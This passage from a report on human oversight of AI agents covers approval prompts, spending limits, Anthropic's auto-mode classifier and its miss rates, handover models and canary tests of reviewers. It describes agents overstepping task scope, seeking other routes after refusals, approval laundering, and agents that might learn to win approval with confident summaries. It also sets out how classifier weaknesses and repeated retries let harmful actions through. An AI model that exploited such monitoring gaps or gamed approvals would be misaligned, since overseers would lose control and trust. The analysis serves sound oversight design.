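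Designers can also make more actions reversible. If a system keeps deleted data for 30 days and the agent can't erase that copy, the owner has 30 days to notice a mistake the agent made in nine seconds. This lowers the harm from a miss (H), which makes a higher acceptance threshold reasonable. Salerno and colleagues suggest that permission prompts should show whether the user could recover from the action, because two deletions can look identical but carry very different risks.

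### Slowing the agent or the reviewer

In veto mode, an agent that pauses between actions gives the person watching it more time to decide. In approval mode, the agent already waits for a decision, so designers sometimes add a delay before the reviewer can respond.

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) tested such a forced pause on people answering science questions with an AI's help. Each person answered 30 two-choice questions. For each one, they chose an answer alone, saw the AI's recommendation, gave a final answer, learned which answer was right, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. In one condition, anyone whose trust was above 8 had to wait ten seconds before giving a final answer. Each condition had 30 people.

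The pause reduced over-reliance, which Srinivasan and Thomason define as switching to the AI's answer when it is wrong. The pause gave people no new information, so some of them must have been able to catch the error with what they already knew. A different delay, which showed that the AI was "thinking", didn't get distrustful users to take good advice more seriously.

Giving trusting users a reason to doubt the AI also reduced over-reliance. In a related test with a real language model, over-reliance at moments of high trust was 56.4% without intervention and 42.4% when the model presented an argument for the other answer. In the earlier experiments, such arguments helped less when people saw them every time. A pause before every request could lose its effect in the same way.

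People reviewing an agent's commands rarely give an independent answer first or learn immediately whether an approval was right. The system also has to detect when a reviewer is too trusting. Srinivasan and Thomason asked people directly about their trust, then tried five ways of estimating it from past answers. None scored above 0.5 at detecting high trust, where 1 means detecting every instance with no false positives.

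The delay from a forced pause depends on how often the agent asks for approval. A ten-second pause on each request would add 100 minutes of waiting to an hour of work with 600 requests, but 50 seconds to an hour with five. Forced pauses therefore suit agents that already ask rarely, and they fail if people spend the ten seconds looking at something else.

### Reviewing plans instead of single commands

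Claude Code users reject 39% of plans. They reject only 7% of permission prompts by Anthropic's March 2026 figure, or 3% by its August figure, although they may reject plans for reasons other than danger. A reviewer who spends five minutes on a plan covering 100 commands spends three seconds per command, but can see what the commands are for. This helps the reviewer tell dangerous commands from safe ones, and it makes delay less disruptive because the work stops once instead of 100 times.

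The evidence on how plan review compares with command review is indirect. Hossain and colleagues found that people approved fewer harmful requests when they could see an action's consequences, but nobody seems to have tested both kinds of review on the same planted harmful actions.

Plan review fails when the agent departs from the plan. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Hossain and colleagues mention a related problem called approval laundering, in which the action that runs differs from the one the user approved. Software could reduce both problems by turning an approved plan into limits on what the agent can do. For instance, if the plan mentions only the test database, the system would block any command that accesses the production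 database.

The timing of the review matters as well. Reichel and colleagues describe an agent that chooses a software component and then builds code and tests around it. A developer who objects at the end has to throw away much of the work, but one who reviews the choice at the start may not yet know enough to object. Reichel and colleagues would pause the agent for review just before it carries out a consequential decision.

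### Limits on spending, deletion and access

A preset limit takes the decision away from a hurried reviewer. An agent's owner might cap its spending at $200 a day, forbid it to delete more than ten files without approval, or withhold the password to the production database. The trading cases provide the best evidence that such limits work at any speed, since Citigroup's hard limits blocked $248 billion of orders that the trader had already approved.

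Yan's data suggest that a rule stops more overreach when it decides the case than when it hands the case back to a person. People who wrote rules let 148 overreaching actions go ahead, and they had approved 133 of those themselves when the assistant asked. Rules that decided automatically blocked 67% of the overreach they covered, whereas people who had chosen to be asked blocked only about a third. The people who forbade actions outright may have been stricter, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the rules alone.

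The rule also blocks useful work. In Yan's experiment, three of the categories contained both actions that the user had requested and actions that went too far, so a single "allow" or "never" rule for any of these categories would have gotten some actions wrong.

For a fast agent, a limit on the total is safer than a limit on each action. With a cap of $50 per purchase, an agent that makes 100 purchases an hour can spend $5,000 in that hour, whereas a daily cap of $200 limits the day's spending to $200 however fast the agent buys. A rule that halts an agent after an unusual burst of deletions is similar to an exchange's circuit breaker.

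Limits can also loosen without anyone deciding to accept more harm. Some tools let a user turn a one-off approval into a lasting permission, but Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a real preference. They also note that agents look for another route after a refusal, and that an agent can stay within its permissions while doing far more than the task required. For example, a spending cap won't stop an agent from rewriting a document nobody asked it to change.

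### Automated review with people handling exceptions

An automated reviewer can check every action without tiring. Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic described in March 2026, uses one. Actions run immediately if they only read files, match a narrow rule the user has written, or edit files inside the project folder, where the user can review the changes later through version control. Everything else goes to a classifier, a second AI model that decides whether to block it.

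The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter gives a one-word answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the same model reviews the action again, reasoning step by step before deciding. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action.

Anthropic tested the stages on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' work, 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

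| Stage | False alarms, ordinary actions | Misses, real overstepping | Misses, synthetic leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they leave out harm that nobody noticed. The classifier did better in the later test against human testers, blocking 89% of the dangerous commands.

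Automated review removes the short decision window and the fatigue, but somebody still has to choose an acceptance threshold. Suppose 100,000 actions reach the classifier and 100 of them are harmful. The fast filter alone would let about seven harmful actions through and block about 8,500 harmless ones. Both stages together would let 17 harmful actions through and block about 400 harmless ones. The second stage therefore avoids roughly 8,100 false alarms but adds ten misses. On these figures, it is worth using only if missing a harmful action is less than about 780 times as bad as blocking a harmless one.

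Anthropic made that trade when it tuned the classifier, and users who keep the default settings accept it without seeing it. The reviewer's threshold has become a rule, like the thresholds that Patriot's designers and Citigroup's risk staff set and other people later worked under. The advantage is that a company can inspect and test this threshold and change it for everyone at once, but a mistake in setting it also affects everyone.

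A needless block does fairly little harm here, because the agent usually tries another way. If each one takes 30 seconds, 780 of them add up to about six and a half hours of delay, and an agent that wipes a database can easily do more damage than that. But false alarms also use up a person's attention. Auto mode stops and calls the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. At a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, harmless actions alone would reach 20 refusals after about 235 checks, compared with about 5,000 at 0.4%.

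The three-refusal rule has a weakness when an agent keeps trying. If each harmful attempt has an independent 17% chance of getting through, there is a 43% chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds before the user is brought in. Real attempts aren't independent, and Anthropic instructs the agent to look for a safer path after a refusal, so the true figure may be much lower.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. These are good cases to send to the user, who knows what they meant. Anthropic calls auto mode arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action, and advises against replacing such review with it on high-stakes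 systems.

### When a person should take over

An agent's recent mistakes may show when it needs closer supervision. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that errors cluster. An agent that misreads a failing test may edit the wrong file, and the confusing result can then lead it to make another mistake.

They model this with a Hawkes process, in which every incident temporarily raises the rate of further incidents:

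current rate = baseline rate + what remains of the increases from past incidents

Suppose an agent normally errs on 1% of its actions, each error raises the risk of another by three percentage points, and that increase halves every ten actions. Just after an error, the risk is 4%. If supervision is worthwhile whenever the risk exceeds 2.5%, a person should take over immediately and hand control back after ten actions without an error. After two errors in quick succession, the risk is 7%, and the person should keep control until the agent has gone 20 actions without an error.

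Records of real agents provide some evidence that incidents cluster. Yan and colleagues found that a model using the history of incidents predicted new ones better than a model without it in 78 held-out coding sessions, which contained 52 incidents. They found the same for 9,017 decisions from a set of benchmark tasks. They call these analyses exploratory, and the labels for the coding errors are provisional.

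They then trained a program to decide when a simulated person should take over. It scored better than leaving either the AI or the person in charge throughout. In runs that began under AI control, the person was in charge for more of the time when incidents had a stronger tendency to trigger others: 0.9% at half the baseline tendency, 46% at the baseline and 74% at one and a half times the baseline.

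The share of time a person was in charge also depended heavily on the cost of human supervision. It was 76% when supervision cost 25% less than the baseline and 14% when it cost 25% more. The more expensive supervision led to more incidents and worse final work. The program's risk aversion hadn't changed, though an outsider might read these results as a growing tolerance for harm.

No people took part in the simulation. It assumes that the supervisor learns of incidents promptly and that checking makes further incidents less likely. It also leaves out emergency stops, because a handover happens after a random delay that the program can shorten but not eliminate. A warning based on earlier mistakes cannot prevent harm from the agent's first mistake, such as deleting a database. Yan and colleagues therefore treat restricted permissions and separate test environments as the first line of defence.

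### Checking a sample afterwards

Reviewers who check finished actions face no countdown and don't delay any work, so tempo hardly affects them. They can't prevent an irreversible harm, but they can find a pattern and change the rules before the harm happens again.

How quickly reviewers find a fault depends on the sample. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, ten of them share the same harmful fault, and reviewers check a random 5%. The chance that the sample includes at least one of the ten is 40% on any given day and 97% within a week. If reviewers recognise only 14% of the harmful actions they check, the chance of finding the fault within a week falls to 39%. Sampling more heavily from deletions, payments and outgoing messages would help, as long as reviewers also check some routine actions in case risky ones have been misclassified as routine.

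Later review can improve decisions made in the moment if reviewers learn the results. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes an experiment in which 450 people solved puzzles with an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. Half earned 20 cents for each correct answer and found out immediately whether they were right. This group rejected 42% of the faulty advice, compared with 20% for the others. Because the experiment combined money with feedback, it can't show which of them helped. Feedback from reviewing a sample of decisions would also arrive later and cover far fewer decisions than the feedback in the experiment.

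### More reviewers, or fewer agents each

Adding reviewers gives each one more time per decision, which affects discrimination and any fatigue from the number of requests. The best argument for it is the earlier workload calculation, in which five reviewers could manage a queue that overwhelmed one. But five reviewers cost five times as much, and they don't help if they lack the information or knowledge to judge a request.

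Having several people check the same request is less efficient than dividing the queue among them. If each reviewer independently catches 14% of harmful actions, two will catch 26% and six will catch about 60%. If each also blocks 2% of harmless actions, six will block about 11%. Real reviewers see the same prompt and tend to miss the same things, so six would probably catch less than 60% of harmful actions.

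Mitchell and colleagues recommend shifts, enforced breaks and rotation between tasks, so that nobody reviews requests for too long. They also recommend separating the reviewer from anyone who benefits when the agent's work goes ahead. Delay matters less to an independent reviewer than to a programmer waiting for the result. But an independent reviewer may know less about what the programmer wanted, which Anthropic's classifier often misjudges.

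### The dispute over slowing down

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents weakens the skills it requires. People who mostly approve a machine's work get less practice doing that work themselves and lose track of what the machine is doing. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, in which a more capable system leaves its operator less prepared to step in when it fails.

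Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make the problem worse. If developers treat users' approvals as a sign of success, approvals from tired users will reward agents for confident summaries that are easy to skim. Agents would then become better at getting approval without becoming safer. The hypothesis is plausible, but they don't demonstrate it in a deployed agent. Some of their evidence for declining skills comes from other activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot.

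One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. One reply is that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts and expects the user to authorise each step. Users may also dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance, which could be a serious practical problem because a user who finds the checks annoying can often turn them off.

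Reichel and colleagues take a more moderate position, rejecting both uninterrupted autonomy and constant intervention. They distinguish speed, the amount of software a team produces in a given time, from pace, how that work is spread over time. An agent could work very fast between a few well-placed stops. They would judge each pause by the attention it requires and the delay and rework it causes. They base their argument on a review of 20 sources about slow software development, 12 of them from outside academic publishing. Most of those sources assume that people write the code themselves, so the case for pacing agents still needs to be tested in experiments.

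The first argument for speed is that agents sit idle while they wait for approval. If an agent asks for approval five times an hour and its user takes three minutes to reply each time, the agent is idle for a quarter of the hour. Reichel and colleagues acknowledge that companies in fast-moving markets sometimes need to deliver quickly and improve quality later.

Slow review can be dangerous too. Zhong and colleagues conclude that frequent, uninformative prompts drive users to allow everything, so a stricter system may end up with less oversight than a lenient one. The delay can also cause harm directly. In May 2021, a software fault made one of Citigroup's systems send a flood of repeated orders, and staff sought approval from the trading desk before stopping it. The Air Force required Patriot crews to get permission before firing, which protected friendly aircraft but left nothing to stop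 a ballistic missile that arrived within minutes. Requiring approval before an agent repairs a security hole during an attack would raise the same difficulty.

These examples are reasons not to slow every action equally. Stopping an agent should usually be quick and need nobody's permission, even if starting a risky action requires time and approval. Where inaction is dangerous, someone has to decide in advance which emergency actions the agent may take.

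### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will require human oversight of some AI systems but leaves most of these design choices open. Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, makers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used.

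The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and interrupt it with a stop button or similar control. For most uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

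Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum decision window or catch rate. A reviewer could have a stop button and training in automation bias but only six seconds per decision. Whether that counts as effective oversight would depend on how regulators and courts interpret "effective." Most coding agents probably fall outside the high-risk categories that Article 14 covers, and the Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes.

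These duties were due to begin in August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as lifts.

### Measuring the effect of tempo

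An organisation can find out whether a faster pace changes its own reviewers' decisions. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors, which they call canaries, to see whether reviewers catch them. To measure the effect of tempo, the organisation would do this at two speeds:

1. Write prompts that show clearly harmful actions, and make sure nothing runs whatever the reviewer answers.
2. Assign reviewers at random to a slow or a fast stream, with the same number of requests and the same share of planted ones in each.
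3. Record which planted actions they block, and which ordinary requests they block that a later check finds harmless.
4. Calculate d-prime and c for each speed.

Random assignment matters because people who have worked fast tend to keep working fast after the pressure ends. Planted items should also be rare, since reviewers who see one every few minutes will start looking for them.

The number of planted items depends on the difference the organisation wants to detect. With a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the standard formula is

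items per tempo = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates. Telling 14% from 28% takes about 130 planted items at each speed. If one request in a hundred is planted, that means 13,000 requests per speed.

The formula assumes the answers are independent, but a careless reviewer will tend to miss several planted items. If each reviewer sees five items and the correlation between answers from the same reviewer is 0.1, the organisation needs about 180 items at each speed, spread over 36 reviewers.

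Suppose the slow group catches 28% and the fast group 14%. The false alarms then show what has changed:

| Result | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d-prime | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow group | 28% | 2% | 1.47 | 1.32 |
| Fast group, if more permissive | 14% | 0.5% | 1.50 | 1.83 |
| Fast group, if worse at telling harm apart | 14% | 6% | 0.47 | 1.32 |

Detecting a drop in the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.5% takes about 860 harmless requests at each speed. Ordinary work supplies plenty of these, but someone has to confirm that they were harmless.

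If the fast group is more permissive, the organisation can repeat the test with an agent that does other work while it waits for an answer. If the difference in c disappears, the reviewers were probably more permissive because they wanted to avoid delays. The organisation can test for deference in the same way by hiding the agent's explanation from half of the reviewers. If the difference remains after both changes, that would be better evidence that pace makes people care less about harm.

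Planted tests are a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues warn, and managers may be tempted to use the results to rank employees. Reviewers who know their jobs depend on catching planted items may learn to recognise those items, or block far more harmless requests to be safe. The organisation would then be measuring how reviewers respond to the new incentive, and could no longer tell how the pace had affected their decisions.
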